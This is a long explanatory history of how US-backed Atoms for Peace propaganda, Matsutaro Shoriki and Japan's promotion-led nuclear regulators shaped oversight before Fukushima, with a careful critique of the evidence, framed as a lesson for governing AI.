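# How state-promoted optimism about nuclear power shaped safety oversight in Japan, and what it suggests for AI

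## What was Atoms for Peace, and who regulated nuclear power in Japan?

Atoms for Peace was a United States government programme to spread civilian nuclear technology around the world. President Dwight D. Eisenhower announced it at the United Nations in December 1953, eight years after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan took up nuclear power within a few years and later built one of the largest reactor fleets in the world. In March 2011, three of those reactors, at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, melted down after a tsunami.

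One explanation of the accident goes back to the 1950s, when American officials, Japanese politicians and newspapers promoted a techno-optimist narrative about atomic energy. Such a narrative presents a technology to the public as a source of progress and plays down or omits its risks. According to this explanation, the promises that won over the public also left Japan's safety regulators too weak to do their job. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar worry, because governments promote it while also being responsible for managing its risks.

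### The speech of December 1953

Much of Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) was about weapons. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States had set off 42 test explosions since July 1945, that the Soviet Union also had the bomb, and that no amount of spending on defence could guarantee the safety of any city. He then proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency, which would guard it and share it out for use in medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity generation in countries short of power. He said peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future", and he wanted to "hasten the day when fear of the atom will begin to disappear".

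The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* quotes a US policy judgement from those years that American reactor programmes were "unlikely to produce economically competitive atomic power for a decade or more". Yet in September 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, publicly looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". Eisenhower spoke frankly about bombs in his speech but did not mention reactor accidents, radiation or nuclear waste.

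Accounts of the programme's purpose differ. The Eisenhower Library stresses the president's alarm at the arms race and his sense of a moral duty to warn the world. The Arms Control Association article agrees that he hoped to draw Moscow into arms control talks, and it credits the programme with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the system of safeguards against diverting nuclear material to weapons. It also describes other motives. The Soviet Union would soon be able to offer nuclear help to poorer countries, and American officials feared a propaganda defeat if they had nothing to offer themselves. A change to US law in August 1954 let American companies sell nuclear technology abroad, partly to rebut the communist charge that Americans cared only about the atom's destructive uses. Two months before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a military strategy that relied on a very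 large nuclear force. During his eight years in office, the American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000.

The speech was more than a cover story, since the agency it proposed exists and carries out inspections. But besides producing electricity, the programme was always also meant to change how people abroad felt about the atom and the United States. Within three months of the speech, changing public feeling had become urgent in Japan.

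### The Lucky Dragon, the petition and the reactor budget

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Shimotaka (2025), in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, writes that it was around 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, was about 160 kilometres to the east with 23 men aboard. Several hours after the explosion, ash began to fall on them. Matashichi Oishi, the boat's refrigeration engineer, licked some and found it gritty and tasteless. He felt dizzy and sick that night, and about a week later his hair began to fall out.

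The boat took two weeks to get home, and the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun broke the story on 16 March. In the meantime, Japan's parliament, the Diet, had taken its first step towards nuclear power. According to Japan Press Weekly's *Espionage behind Japan's first nuclear reactor* (2011), a hostile account from a left-wing weekly, three conservative parties submitted a budget amendment on 3 March that included 235 million yen for a reactor, and the lower house passed it the next day. Yasuhiro Nakasone, a future prime minister, took the lead.

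Nakasone had visited the United States the year before and was responding to Eisenhower's proposal, according to Takekawa's *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power* (2012). The budget surprised Japan's physicists. The Allied occupation had banned nuclear research until 1952, and since then members of the Japan Science Council, the scientists' official representative body, had been arguing over whether such research would end up serving weapons. They had asked for an institute for basic nuclear physics. After the vote, they pressed for research to be peaceful and open, and for scientists to have a democratic say in it. The following April, the New Zealand newspaper Press carried a report from Tokyo, *Atom Research by Japan* (1955), that the government had hardly used the money.

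The lower house voted for a reactor 12 days before the public heard about the Lucky Dragon, and some 20 months before the first exhibition that the US government helped to run in Tokyo. The later campaign therefore cannot explain that vote.

The news of the boat caused a panic about contaminated fish and then a mass movement against hydrogen bombs. In April 1954, 500 fishmongers and sushi dealers who had lost their customers met at Tokyo's Tsukiji market and launched a signature drive, and some of the organisers had experience from earlier peace and labour campaigns. The movement is usually said to have begun a month later with a petition by housewives in Suginami, a ward of Tokyo, but Nishimoto (1995), in *History of Hiroshima*, calls this lore. Suginami did provide the model, and within a month of its start the council there had 265,000 signatures, equal to 68 per cent of the ward's population.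 Takekawa gives a national total of 14 million just after one of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, and more than 30 million by August 1955, which was over a third of Japan's population. The organisers then held a world conference in Hiroshima, which Mizukawa (2025), in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, describes as the culmination of the campaign.

The signatories were asking for an end to nuclear bombs, and they could sign without opposing reactors. Takekawa found that Japan's three biggest newspapers supported the peaceful use of nuclear power while also supporting a ban on nuclear weapons. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many people feared nuclear power stations in 1954, and a doubtful baseline for measuring any later change in opinion.

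American officials saw the movement mainly as a threat to the alliance. *Pacifying Anti-American Sentiments* (2004), an article in a Japanese journal of the history of science, reports that a board of the US National Security Council decided very soon after the incident that bringing reactors to Japan would help counter communist propaganda and anti-American feeling. From January 1955, Matsutaro Shoriki, the owner of the Yomiuri, ran a press campaign for the peaceful use of nuclear energy with American support, and the exhibitions followed.

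### The oversight bodies

Shoriki soon moved from promoting nuclear power in print to directing nuclear policy. The table describes the law and the four most important bodies.

| Year | Law or body | Where it sat | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Atomic Energy Basic Law | Act of the Diet | Set the purposes and limits of nuclear development |
| 1956 | Atomic Energy Commission | Cabinet Office, in the law as it stood by 2004 | Planned national nuclear policy |
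| 1978 | Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) | Cabinet Office, in the law as it stood by 2004 | Set safety guidelines and double-checked the regulator |
| 2001 | Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) | The industry ministry, METI | Regulated nuclear power plants |
| 2012 | Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) | External organ of the Environment Ministry | Took over from NISA and the NSC |

The Diet enacted the Basic Law on 19 December 1955, and the Atomic Energy Commission began work on 1 January 1956, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The mission*. Japanese Law Translation's *Atomic Energy Basic Act* (1955), which includes amendments up to 2004, opens with the purpose of securing energy, advancing science and promoting industry "by encouraging the research, development and utilization of nuclear energy". Under the next article, this work should aim to ensure safety. The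 1955 wording may have been different, but in NISA's time the law made development the goal and safety a condition on it.

Shoriki was the commission's first head. The Asahi Shimbun's *Fake report helped justify need for atomic energy commission* reports that the government used a false official report to argue for creating the commission. Keiya Toyonaga, the young bureaucrat who had to write the report, told the newspaper that only the United States had a commission of this kind. He had advised his superior to set up a stronger administrative body, because he thought a commission's responsibility would be vague.

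For its first 22 years the nuclear programme had no separate safety commission. In 1978 the Diet created the NSC to handle safety and left policy to the older commission. The same reform moved the licensing of commercial plants from the prime minister to the head of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which was in charge of promoting nuclear power. In 2001 MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and the government set up NISA as a specialised safety agency inside it. According to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), METI still had the final say on licences and was "an aggressive advocate" of nuclear power.

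After the accident the Diet abolished this arrangement. The law that created the NRA took effect on 19 September 2012, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries* (2024) notes its emphasis on independent regulation. The NRA merged NISA, the NSC and the science ministry's radiation monitoring. A news report of the time, *Japan gets a new nuclear safety body, now needs to write rules*, explained that the NRA has the same legal status as Japan's competition authority. The reorganisation was meant to break up the closed circle of nuclear experts in government, industry and universities, nicknamed the "nuclear village".

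### The accident of 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The three reactors then running at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so pumps must keep cooling it, and the earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid. Emergency diesel generators took over. Less than an hour later the tsunami flooded most of them, along with much of the electrical equipment that distributed their power. The operators could no longer cool the reactors, the water around the fuel boiled away, and over the next few days all three cores melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the reactor buildings, radioactive material escaped, and the authorities ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. More than 100,000 people left their homes. Engineers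 call this a severe accident, meaning one that goes beyond what the plant's designers had planned for and seriously damages the core. The Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission, NAIIC, concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and preventable.

### What "independent" and "captured" mean

Regulatory independence is a regulator's ability to decide on safety grounds against the wishes of industry and of the ministries that promote it. That is hard to observe directly. The IAEA's standard, which the National Research Council quotes at length, asks for enough authority, staff and money, freedom from political and economic pressure, and no duties that conflict with safety. For a historical case it helps to turn this into things that somebody can look up:

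- **Legal position:** which minister the regulator answers to, and what else that minister is responsible for.
- **Budget:** who sets it, and whether a promoting ministry can cut it.
- **Staff and expertise:** whether the regulator's own people can check an operator's calculations or have to borrow experts from the industry.
- **Power to order changes:** whether the regulator can make the owner of an existing plant upgrade it or shut it down.
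- **Record:** whether it has used that power when the owner objected.

The record deserves the most weight, because the other features can look fine on paper. Japan's government assured the IAEA in 2004 that the law "substantially separated" NISA's functions from promotion. An IAEA review mission in 2007 commended Japan for updating its legal framework. The accident happened four years later, and investigations found that the regulator had not been independent.

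A regulator can be independent without being hostile to the industry. The National Research Council points out that a regulator should also be free from pressure by nuclear power's opponents. It notes that an American plant can log over 100 small problems in a day. Operators report such problems more readily when they expect fair treatment.

METI had a dual mandate, meaning that it had a duty both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Regulatory capture is when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to regulate. The two require different evidence, though people often confuse them. A dual mandate is written into law, but capture has to be inferred from decisions, such as rules that the regulator delayed, softened or left to the companies. A regulator with no duty to promote the industry could still be captured, for instance because only the industry has the engineers, and an agency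 with a dual mandate could in principle be strict.

The safety myth is the belief that a serious accident could not happen in Japan. Officials, companies and regulators promoted it in public, and people inside the industry later came to believe it themselves.

### The claim under test

The claim is that promotion produced public support for nuclear power, and that this support, along with the promises that had secured it, weakened oversight. Each step needs its own evidence. More than half a century passed between the first reactor budget and the accident, and a story that long can feel convincing simply because it starts with propaganda and ends with a meltdown.

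To show that promotion produced support, we would want to see opinion among the people the campaign reached change by more than it was already changing. One reason for caution is that Takekawa found the big newspapers writing hopefully about atomic energy from 1945 onwards, long before Eisenhower's speech.

Showing that public support weakened oversight requires evidence of particular safety measures that officials or companies put off, either because the measures would have contradicted what they had told the public or because nobody outside was pressing for them. Polls showing public approval are not enough. The case also has to address the possibility that the regulator would have been just as weak without Atoms for Peace. NAIIC, in a passage that the National Research Council quotes, traced the capture of the regulators to their lack of expertise, and a ministry can lack nuclear engineers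 whether or not exhibitions have promoted nuclear power to the public.

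## How were the Atoms for Peace exhibitions in Japan run, and what did they show?

On 22 March 1954, six days after the Yomiuri broke the news of the Lucky Dragon, a US defence official named G. B. Erskine sent the National Security Council's Operations Coordinating Board a memo proposing American-built reactors for Japan and Berlin. He argued that "a vigorous offensive on the non-war uses of atomic energy" could counter the propaganda he expected from the Russians and would also limit "the harm already done in Japan". Japan Press Weekly's *A memo by US assistant to secretary of defense* (2011) treats the plan as cover for more hydrogen bomb tests. American forces did carry out five more that spring, but Erskine's own words are about public opinion.

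The board set up a working group two days later, and officials began looking for anything they could publicise in Japan. *Thoughts re Japanese Flap* (1954), a memo of 26 March, asked whether the State Department had yet invited any Japanese to a nuclear energy conference at the University of Michigan, and whether it should publicise the invitations. A proposal of 28 April called for exhibitions on peaceful atomic energy, which the United States Information Agency (USIA) would organise through its offices abroad, known as USIS. According to *The Coming of a Second Sun* (Zwigenberg, 2012), the proposal also called for contacts with Japanese scientists, journalists and politicians who were friendly to the United States.

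### Shibata, Watson and the Hopkins visit

The most useful of these contacts was Matsutaro Shoriki, who owned the Yomiuri newspaper and a television network. His right-hand man, Hidetoshi Shibata, had become known for breaking a strike at the paper and had helped him bring American television technology to Japan. In his memoirs, Shibata described meeting Daniel Watson, an American in Tokyo who claimed to represent the White House. He told Watson that the Japanese have a saying about controlling poison with poison, and that "we can use the good side of nuclear power to smash anti-nuclear sentiment".

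Zwigenberg notes that another historian, Masakatsu Yamazaki, doubts the scene was so dramatic, although Yamazaki found US documents confirming that Watson worked there in those years and helped with the USIS campaign. In a 1994 television documentary, Watson also talked about meeting Shibata. Takekawa cites a guess that the two men first discussed working together in the autumn of 1954, as the petition against hydrogen bombs was spreading.

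By the end of 1954 Shibata had a written plan, which survives in abridged form in a CIA cable of 31 December. He wanted to invite John Jay Hopkins, president of General Dynamics, which had built the first nuclear submarine. Earlier that month Hopkins had called for an atomic "Marshall Plan" to install power reactors in poorer countries, especially in Asia. Shibata wanted him in Japan by early February, "in ample time to influence the outcome of the general elections", and offered Shoriki's newspaper and television network to publicise the visit. Hopkins did not come until May, after Shoriki had won a seat in the February election on a platform of peaceful atomic energy.

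According to the CIA's *Exploitation of Atoms for Peace Program in Japan* (1955), CIA officers also passed on an offer from an influential Japanese media figure, whom the memo does not name, to run a travelling campaign through streets, schools and public halls. Japanese artists and printers would rework CIA material to play down or hide its origin, because the Japanese public was thought unlikely to accept anything with USIA's name on it. That prediction was wrong. Crowds came to the exhibition when it opened in November, even though USIS was openly its co-sponsor and Eisenhower had sent a message for the opening ceremony.

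Shoriki's attempts to bring Hopkins to Japan had failed until the spring of 1955, when a CIA officer arranged an introduction to a director of General Dynamics who happened to be visiting family in Japan. The officer also supplied a parting gift for the director, a huge porcelain plate commemorating the Yomiuri that he had found in a junk shop. But Shoriki's people hung the plate in their own boardroom and gave the director a kimono instead.

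Hopkins brought several scientists with him, including the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Lawrence Hafstad. According to a CIA cable of 20 May 1955, he paid for the travel and the Yomiuri paid for everything in Japan. The cable's writer was pleased that the visit had pushed an American underwater atomic test off the front pages. Shoriki had assembled a group of leading businessmen and politicians to impress the visitors. The group wanted a reactor, but hinted at it so delicately that Hopkins left "somewhat confused" about what they expected of him. The campaign had a Cold War purpose, but American companies were also competing for Japanese business. A General Electric representative had been telling his Japanese contacts that General Dynamics was a "newly rich" company and that his own could do just as much for them.

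### What the CIA file shows about Shoriki

The CIA has since declassified papers from its file on Shoriki, in which he appears as PODAM. An officer at the agency's Japan base wrote the best known of them, *PODAM/Japanese Public Opinion Regarding Atomic Energy* (1955), on 18 November, while the Tokyo exhibition was still running. He reported that a colleague had got to know PODAM about a year earlier, persuaded him to take a consistently anti-communist editorial line, and then interested him in peaceful atomic energy. PODAM's enthusiasm had led him to co-sponsor the exhibition. PODAM and USIS "did not always hit it off", and the base had sometimes had to step in to keep the partnership going. The officer added that an American news agency was planning an article praising USIS for reversing Japan's attitude to atomic energy, and that the head of USIS in Tokyo had generously given the base the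 real credit for "this turnabout".

Historians should be wary of treating this memo as evidence of influence. Its author was reporting his own office's success to his superiors only 17 days after the exhibition opened, and cited no measure of public opinion. The dates don't fit well either. If the CIA met Shoriki around November 1954, the Yomiuri had already held its own atomic exhibition that August, and Takekawa found that it had run hopeful articles by physicists as early as 1946. In a CIA dispatch of 5 July 1955, another officer wrote that the Hopkins visit was the first time since the war that the major Japanese media had done anything but "look askance at the atom". Takekawa's reading of the newspapers shows that this was untrue, though the officer did warn that he had not taken part in most of the events and might have some facts wrong.

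A letter from Shoriki to Eisenhower is attached to the November memo. He told the president that visitors to the exhibition "have lost all their bitter memories of the past", described schoolchildren arriving in groups with their teachers, and asked for American help with Japan's atomic development. CIA staff put the letter into English and typed it for his signature, so the phrasing may not be entirely his.

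The file is better evidence of what Shoriki wanted. He was a committed anti-communist who wanted, among other things, to secure a place for private companies in nuclear power before the government could monopolise it. He was also very ambitious. According to the July dispatch, he featured himself in press coverage of the Hopkins visit as "the Prometheus who was bringing this fire to Japan". An informant in the CIA's *Opinion on SHORIKI Matsutaro's Intentions* (1955) said that he planned to promote himself to American officials with a letter of thanks to Eisenhower and a biography published in the United States, and that he meant to become prime minister. The agency rated this report as tentative, but the letter was real and a biography came out in New York in 1957. Another informant, in the CIA's *Atoms for Peace Show/Political Observations/Hiroshima Maidens/Emergence of Matsutaro Shoriki*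 (1955), said that he tried to buy the exhibition's "swimming pool reactor" and set it up on his own property. The organisers refused, explaining that it would be useless without uranium, and the refusal annoyed him.

A CIA cable of 13 December 1955 describes Shoriki pressing Washington for a regional nuclear centre, or at least the promise of a reactor, because he felt his political future depended on some success while the current cabinet lasted. On 1 January 1956, less than three weeks after the Tokyo exhibition closed, he became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. CIA officers wanted to support him in the job, and one suggested in the CIA's *Support For Matsutaro SHORIKI* (1956) that he ask to visit the United States himself, so that Washington would not seem to be pushing its help on the Japanese.

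None of this proves that Shoriki was a paid agent who promoted nuclear power on American orders. One CIA summary calls him a "contact". Reports of three meetings in June 1955 with a member of his circle each record that no money changed hands, though three meetings are a small sample. The officers suspected that this intermediary knew whom they worked for, but the papers do not establish how much Shoriki knew. The Americans also did not always get what they wanted. Officials stated in the CIA's *Japan Atomic Energy Program* (1956) that they would naturally like Japan to buy American reactors, but Japan's first commercial power reactor was British.

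Shoriki and the Americans probably used each other. For the history of oversight, Shoriki's personal stake in quick results as head of the new commission matters more than who was leading. He also kept close control of one of the country's largest newspapers. A 1956 CIA report describes him reading each issue and personally scolding reporters who strayed from its editorial line.

### The Tokyo exhibition

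The exhibition opened in Hibiya Park in central Tokyo on 1 November 1955 and ran for six weeks. Guides led visitors along a set route that took at least an hour and a half, according to a USIA telegram of 16 December 1955. Visitors saw photographs and films about the use of atomic energy in power generation, transport and medicine. The exhibits that toured Japan also included a full-size model of an experimental reactor and a model of nuclear fission that used electric lights.

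The most popular exhibit was the "magic hands", a pair of mechanical arms for handling radioactive material by remote control. Visitors could try them out, and in Hiroshima some used them to pick up a brush and write the words for "peace" and "atomic energy". The arms exist because the material is too dangerous to touch, but visitors experienced it as safely under control.

USIS produced a brochure with bright pictures of futuristic machines. In it, Joseph Evans, the head of USIS in Tokyo, promised that the atom would contribute to economic growth, more leisure, longer lives and peace. Zwigenberg found that the brochure never uses the Japanese word for the atomic bomb. Visitors bought about 200,000 copies, and the money helped Shoriki's newspaper, the Yomiuri, cut its losses on the exhibition.

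American officials put total attendance at about 350,000, while the Yomiuri publicly claimed 370,000. Either figure is high for a show that moved people through so slowly. Students made up 45 per cent of the audience and white-collar workers another 33 per cent. Only 6 per cent were industrial workers, a poor result for a campaign against communism. The total also overstates enthusiasm, because teachers decided whether school parties went. Still, the exhibition appealed across party lines. One of the CIA's informants was struck by how delighted Inejiro Asanuma, a leader of the Socialist Party, was at the preview.

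After Tokyo, the exhibition went to ten more cities, where local newspapers sponsored it, and by August 1957 it had drawn 2.6 million visitors, according to the Chugoku Shimbun's *Peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2011).

The Yomiuri's earlier exhibition, in August 1954, also promoted atomic energy, but it included displays of bomb damage and gear from the Lucky Dragon. The exhibition it held with USIS fifteen months later left out the harm. The Yomiuri was already optimistic about atomic energy before that partnership, so American involvement probably influenced the omission more than the optimism.

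The omission is also relevant to the safety myth. According to the surviving descriptions of the exhibition, the organisers promised abundance and did not mention accidents, even to claim that reactors could not have them. An explicit assurance of safety would have to come from elsewhere, and people in Hiroshima began asking for one.

### The reactor that Hiroshima did not get

Some Americans thought Hiroshima, the first city to suffer an atomic bomb, should also be the first to benefit from atomic power. In the autumn of 1954 Thomas Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for a power plant in Japan as "a dramatic and Christian gesture". In January 1955 Congressman Sidney Yates introduced a motion to build one in Hiroshima, to make the atom "an instrument for kilowatts rather than killing".

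Hiroshima's mayor, Shinzo Hamai, welcomed the reactor proposal within days and said that it would comfort the souls of the dead. Leading scientists at the local university agreed with him. The Hiroshima branch of Gensuikyo, the council against atomic and hydrogen bombs, opposed it and sent the press five objections. Its main worries were that the reactor might serve military purposes and that an enemy might bomb it in a future war, with radiation a secondary concern. Ichiro Moritaki, a philosopher at the university who became a leader of the survivors' movement, asked for more careful thought. The local newspaper, the Chugoku Shimbun, ran articles by scientists and doctors about the dangers of radiation and nuclear waste.

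The Eisenhower administration never backed the proposal, and it lapsed. American officials did not want people to connect reactors with the bomb, and a reactor offered as atonement would have linked the two. USIA had turned down the idea of a Hiroshima exhibition in 1955 for the same reason.

### The exhibition in the bomb museum

A year later the officials had changed their minds, and the exhibition came to the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum. The museum, which had opened only in 1955, displayed objects damaged by the bomb. The city moved more than 2,000 of them to a public hall to make room for the exhibition.

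City officials said no other building was big enough. But *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* (Yamashita, 2025) reports that, at a public discussion in March 1956, the head of the city's industry bureau said USIA had asked for the move because the relics could interfere with the exhibition's purpose. Abol Fotouhi, who ran the American Cultural Center in Hiroshima, said the aim was to show "only peaceful uses".

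The removal caused an outcry. Gensuikyo said that it did not oppose the exhibition itself, but that behind the relics stood 200,000 victims. Others asked why the city and prefecture could afford this when survivors needed medical care, which neither the American nor the Japanese government was then paying for. At the March discussion, a speaker from a mothers' organisation raised the danger of radiation. A Professor Fujiwara of Hiroshima University replied that it was "absurd" to think an advanced nation like America would knowingly send unprotected nuclear material abroad, an assurance that rested entirely on trust in the supplier. When somebody called the museum's objects relics, he asked whether the place was a shrine.

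The exhibition opened on 27 May 1956 and drew about 109,500 people in 22 days, according to the Chugoku Shimbun's *Evolution of the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum, Part 2* (2019). It was a big event in Hiroshima, which was still poor and partly in ruins. The guides wore the latest American fashions, and one report compared it to a fashion show. Takashi Hiraoka, then a young journalist and later mayor, remembered that "everything it talked about was like a dream".

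Several visitors nevertheless noticed gaps in the exhibition. Koichiro Tanabe, a writer, supported atomic power in principle but said the exhibition had not eased his worry about radioactive waste, which he had heard the Americans were burying deep in the ground. Heiichi Fujii, who led the prefecture's survivors, wanted treatment for bomb-related illness to come first. Moritaki asked why there was nothing about waste, and what the operators would do if a reactor malfunctioned. These are basic questions for any regulator, and he put them to the promoters a year before Japan had a working reactor.

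The US government donated some of the displays to the city, which showed them in the museum during an exposition in 1958 and kept them there until 1967. A USIS dispatch from January 1958, quoted by the Chugoku Shimbun, described the layout as an advantage because visitors would see the effects of the bomb first and peaceful atomic energy last, "thus tempering" their first impression. The museum's director, Shogo Nagaoka, had objected that his museum was not there to praise nuclear power, but the mayor overruled him.

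### Did the exhibition change minds in Hiroshima?

In August 1956 survivors from across Japan founded a national organisation, Hidankyo, which endorsed the peaceful use of atomic energy. Moritaki himself declared in Nagasaki that atomic power must become "a servant for the happiness and prosperity of humankind". Zwigenberg compares this with the quarrel over the reactor in early 1955 and infers that the campaign changed the minds of many former opponents.

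Zwigenberg cites some direct testimony. A group of young women scarred by the bomb said they had been anxious about the exhibition at first, but had learned from it that atomic power could also serve human progress. A merchant whose parents and children had all died in the bombing was so moved that he donated a television set as a prize for the tour's millionth visitor. It would be condescending to dismiss these people as dupes, but their words reached the public or the archives through the organisers. The Chugoku Shimbun was a sponsor, and Zwigenberg notes that critical articles had disappeared from its pages. The merchant's story comes from Fotouhi's papers.

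The comparison between 1955 and 1956 is weaker than it looks, because a person could reasonably oppose a permanent reactor nearby and still enjoy a three-week exhibition. Gensuikyo's main objections to the reactor, that it might serve the military or attract an attack, did not apply to a display of models. The reactor plan failed because it lacked support in Washington, so its failure is poor evidence of how strong the local opposition was.

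Much of the support also predated the campaign. In the city's 1948 Peace Declaration, Hamai had supported peaceful atomic power, and Arata Osada, a survivor who collected children's accounts of the bombing, praised it in 1951. The city, the prefecture, the university and the newspaper all agreed to sponsor the exhibition before the public in Hiroshima had seen it, so their support did not come from touring the exhibits.

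Moritaki did reverse his position, some ten weeks after seeing the exhibition. But he had come away from it asking about waste and malfunctions, so it probably wasn't what converted him. Zwigenberg offers another reason, which is that Hidankyo was campaigning for compensation and could not risk alienating conservative politicians who favoured nuclear power. The mood of the time also mattered. Makoto Kitanishi, who helped to organise the world conferences against the bomb, later recalled that "it was unthinkable to criticize science".

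The exhibition probably reassured some visitors, and because every major institution in the city backed it, it made doubters easier to ignore. The evidence that it won over the public en masse is weak. It is clearer that survivors' organisations mostly stopped asking hard questions about reactors, even though they had more moral authority than anyone to ask such questions about radiation. Gensuikin, a group that split from Gensuikyo in the 1960s, did not campaign against nuclear power until 1971. Moritaki came to regret what he had said in Nagasaki, and in 1975 he called for an end to every use of the atom.

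## Did the exhibitions, newspapers and popular entertainment change Japanese opinion?

The evidence from Hiroshima is mostly individual testimony, but in Tokyo USIS also surveyed people at the Hibiya Park exhibition before and after the tour. On 16 December 1955, four days after the exhibition closed, USIA's Tokyo office cabled Washington the answers to what it called "four key questions".

| Opinion | Before the tour | After the tour | Change in points |
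|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to benefit personally from atomic energy in their lifetime | About 76% | 87% | +11 |
| Wanted Japan to go ahead with atomic research on a broad scale | 76% | 85% | +9 |
| Thought the United States had made the greatest strides in peaceful uses | 57% | 71% | +14 |
| Thought the Soviet Union had (same question) | 19% | 9% | −10 |
| Believed the United States sincerely wanted to share its atomic know-how | 41% | 53% | +12 |

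The Tokyo office judged the exhibition particularly effective at "overcoming fear" of nuclear technology, but none of the four questions was about fear. We can't tell from the answers whether visitors thought a reactor could have an accident, or whether they would have accepted a reactor in their own town. The two largest gains were in opinions of the United States. Japan Press Weekly's *Largest psychological operation in history* (2011) quotes an August 1956 report in which the Operations Coordinating Board likewise credited the exhibition with improving Japanese opinion of "U.S. progress and intentions" in atomic energy.

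### How far to trust the survey

The Tokyo office did not tell Washington how many people it had questioned. If it had put the first question to 100 people on the way in and a different 100 on the way out, chance alone would produce a gap of at least about 11 points one time in twenty. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would produce a gap of more than 3 or 4 points just as rarely.

Bruno, in *L’exposition sur les usages pacifiques de l’énergie atomique (1955-1957)*, reports that USIS asked visitors similar questions at six stops on the tour. The share who expected to benefit personally rose from 74 to 85 per cent, again 11 points, so the result is probably not a fluke. The rise is arguably even impressive, because three-quarters of the visitors already expected to benefit and the tour won over nearly half of the rest.

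It is less clear what the rise measures. USIS questioned people minutes after guides had shown them cancer treatments and model reactors, and Bruno suspects that some of them were simply inclined to say yes. But half the visitors told USIS on the way in that they worried about military uses of atomic energy, and half still said so on the way out. If people had only been trying to please their hosts, fewer should have reported that worry as they left. It seems more likely that visitors responded to what the exhibition covered and kept their opinions about what it left out. Nobody seems to have asked them again a month or a year later.

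The bigger problem is that visitors were already more hopeful than the general public when they arrived. In US surveys of the Japanese public in January and June 1956, only a minority expected to benefit from atomic energy in their lifetimes. About 76 per cent of visitors entering the Hibiya Park exhibition expected to. Even if the wording of the questions differed a little, the gap was at least 26 points, more than double what the tour added.

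The Yomiuri ran its own exit poll of 2,484 visitors. About 80 per cent rated the exhibition excellent or better, and 92 per cent thought that developing peaceful uses of atomic energy would make society happier. The newspaper also asked whether Japan should develop atomic energy as fast as possible, to keep up with the world, or take its time and stay within the country's means. Shoriki wanted to move fast, but only 37 per cent of visitors chose speed. Another 58 per cent preferred to take time, though Bruno notes that many of these still hoped for quick progress.

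### What 2.5 million visitors could do to national opinion

Suppose the 11-point rise was real and lasted. About 2.5 million people visited the exhibitions, in a country of roughly 90 million, or about one person in 36. The effect on national opinion would then be:

11 points × (2.5 million ÷ 90 million) ≈ 0.3 points

No opinion poll could detect a change that small. Even under more generous assumptions, the change would have been small. The national figure would have moved by a little over 3 points if every visitor had persuaded ten friends as thoroughly as the tour persuaded the visitors, and by 2.8 points if every visitor had arrived hostile and left converted.

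The crowds were also less remarkable than they look, because Japanese families in the 1950s liked big exhibitions whatever the subject. Bruno points out that a single fair about the United States, held at Nishinomiya near Osaka in 1950, drew more than two million people.

So if the campaign changed national opinion greatly, it did so mainly among people who never went to the exhibitions. Schools may have spread its influence, because teachers who brought a class presumably talked about the visit in lessons. Any effect on the children would have shown up in polls of adults only years later, after they had heard much else about nuclear power.

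USIA also supplied Japanese radio stations with 18,000 hours of programmes on atomic subjects in the year to September 1955, according to a USIA report cited by Japan Press Weekly. That is 49 hours a day, so it must be a total across many stations. The figure covers only what USIA supplied, not how much the stations broadcast or whether anyone listened.

The exhibition may have mattered most to the people who made decisions. About 500 guests, most of them from politics, universities and the press, attended the opening in Tokyo. That morning the Yomiuri printed comments from 13 scientists and industrialists, all of them pleased. One hoped the exhibition would be worth more than a hundred debates if the public could grasp what atomic energy really was, and the headline over another's comments was a call for action instead of argument. These men already supported nuclear power. They wanted the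 exhibition to reduce discussion, which is a different aim from changing minds, and no survey of visitors could measure it.

### When did national opinion change?

By the start of 1956, American officials believed they had won over the Japanese public. *Japan, the Atomic Bomb, and the “Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Power”* (Tanaka and Kuznick, 2011) quotes a report that called the change between 1954 and 1955 "spectacular" and said that "atom hysteria was almost eliminated". The surviving polls of the general public are patchy, but they do not fit that account.

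| Date | Who asked | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Asahi | 91% had heard of the Lucky Dragon incident | Bruno |
| August 1955 | Yomiuri | 51% were interested in peaceful atomic energy | Bruno |
| More than a year after the Asahi poll | USIS | 79% had heard of peaceful uses of atomic energy | Bruno |
| April 1956 | USIS | 60% thought atomic energy would be "more of a curse than a boon" | Tanaka and Kuznick |
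| 1956 | Not named | 70% equated "atom" with "harmful" | Tanaka and Kuznick |
| 1958 | Not named | 30% equated "atom" with "harmful" | Tanaka and Kuznick |

In the Yomiuri's poll, only 20 per cent worried about military uses, against the 50 per cent that USIS found among visitors. But the newspaper combined the people who were not worried with those who didn't know, and printed a single figure of 59 per cent for both. Bruno calls this choice highly questionable. It made the public look calmer than it may have been, three months before the newspaper's own exhibition.

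The April 1956 result is harder to dismiss, because USIS had every reason to hope for a better one. Its exhibition had closed in Tokyo and was already touring, the newspapers had been writing about atomic energy for months, and three in five Japanese still expected it to do more harm than good. (Bruno dates the American surveys of that year to January and June and also mentions "curse" as the dominant association, so this may be one of the same surveys under a different date.)

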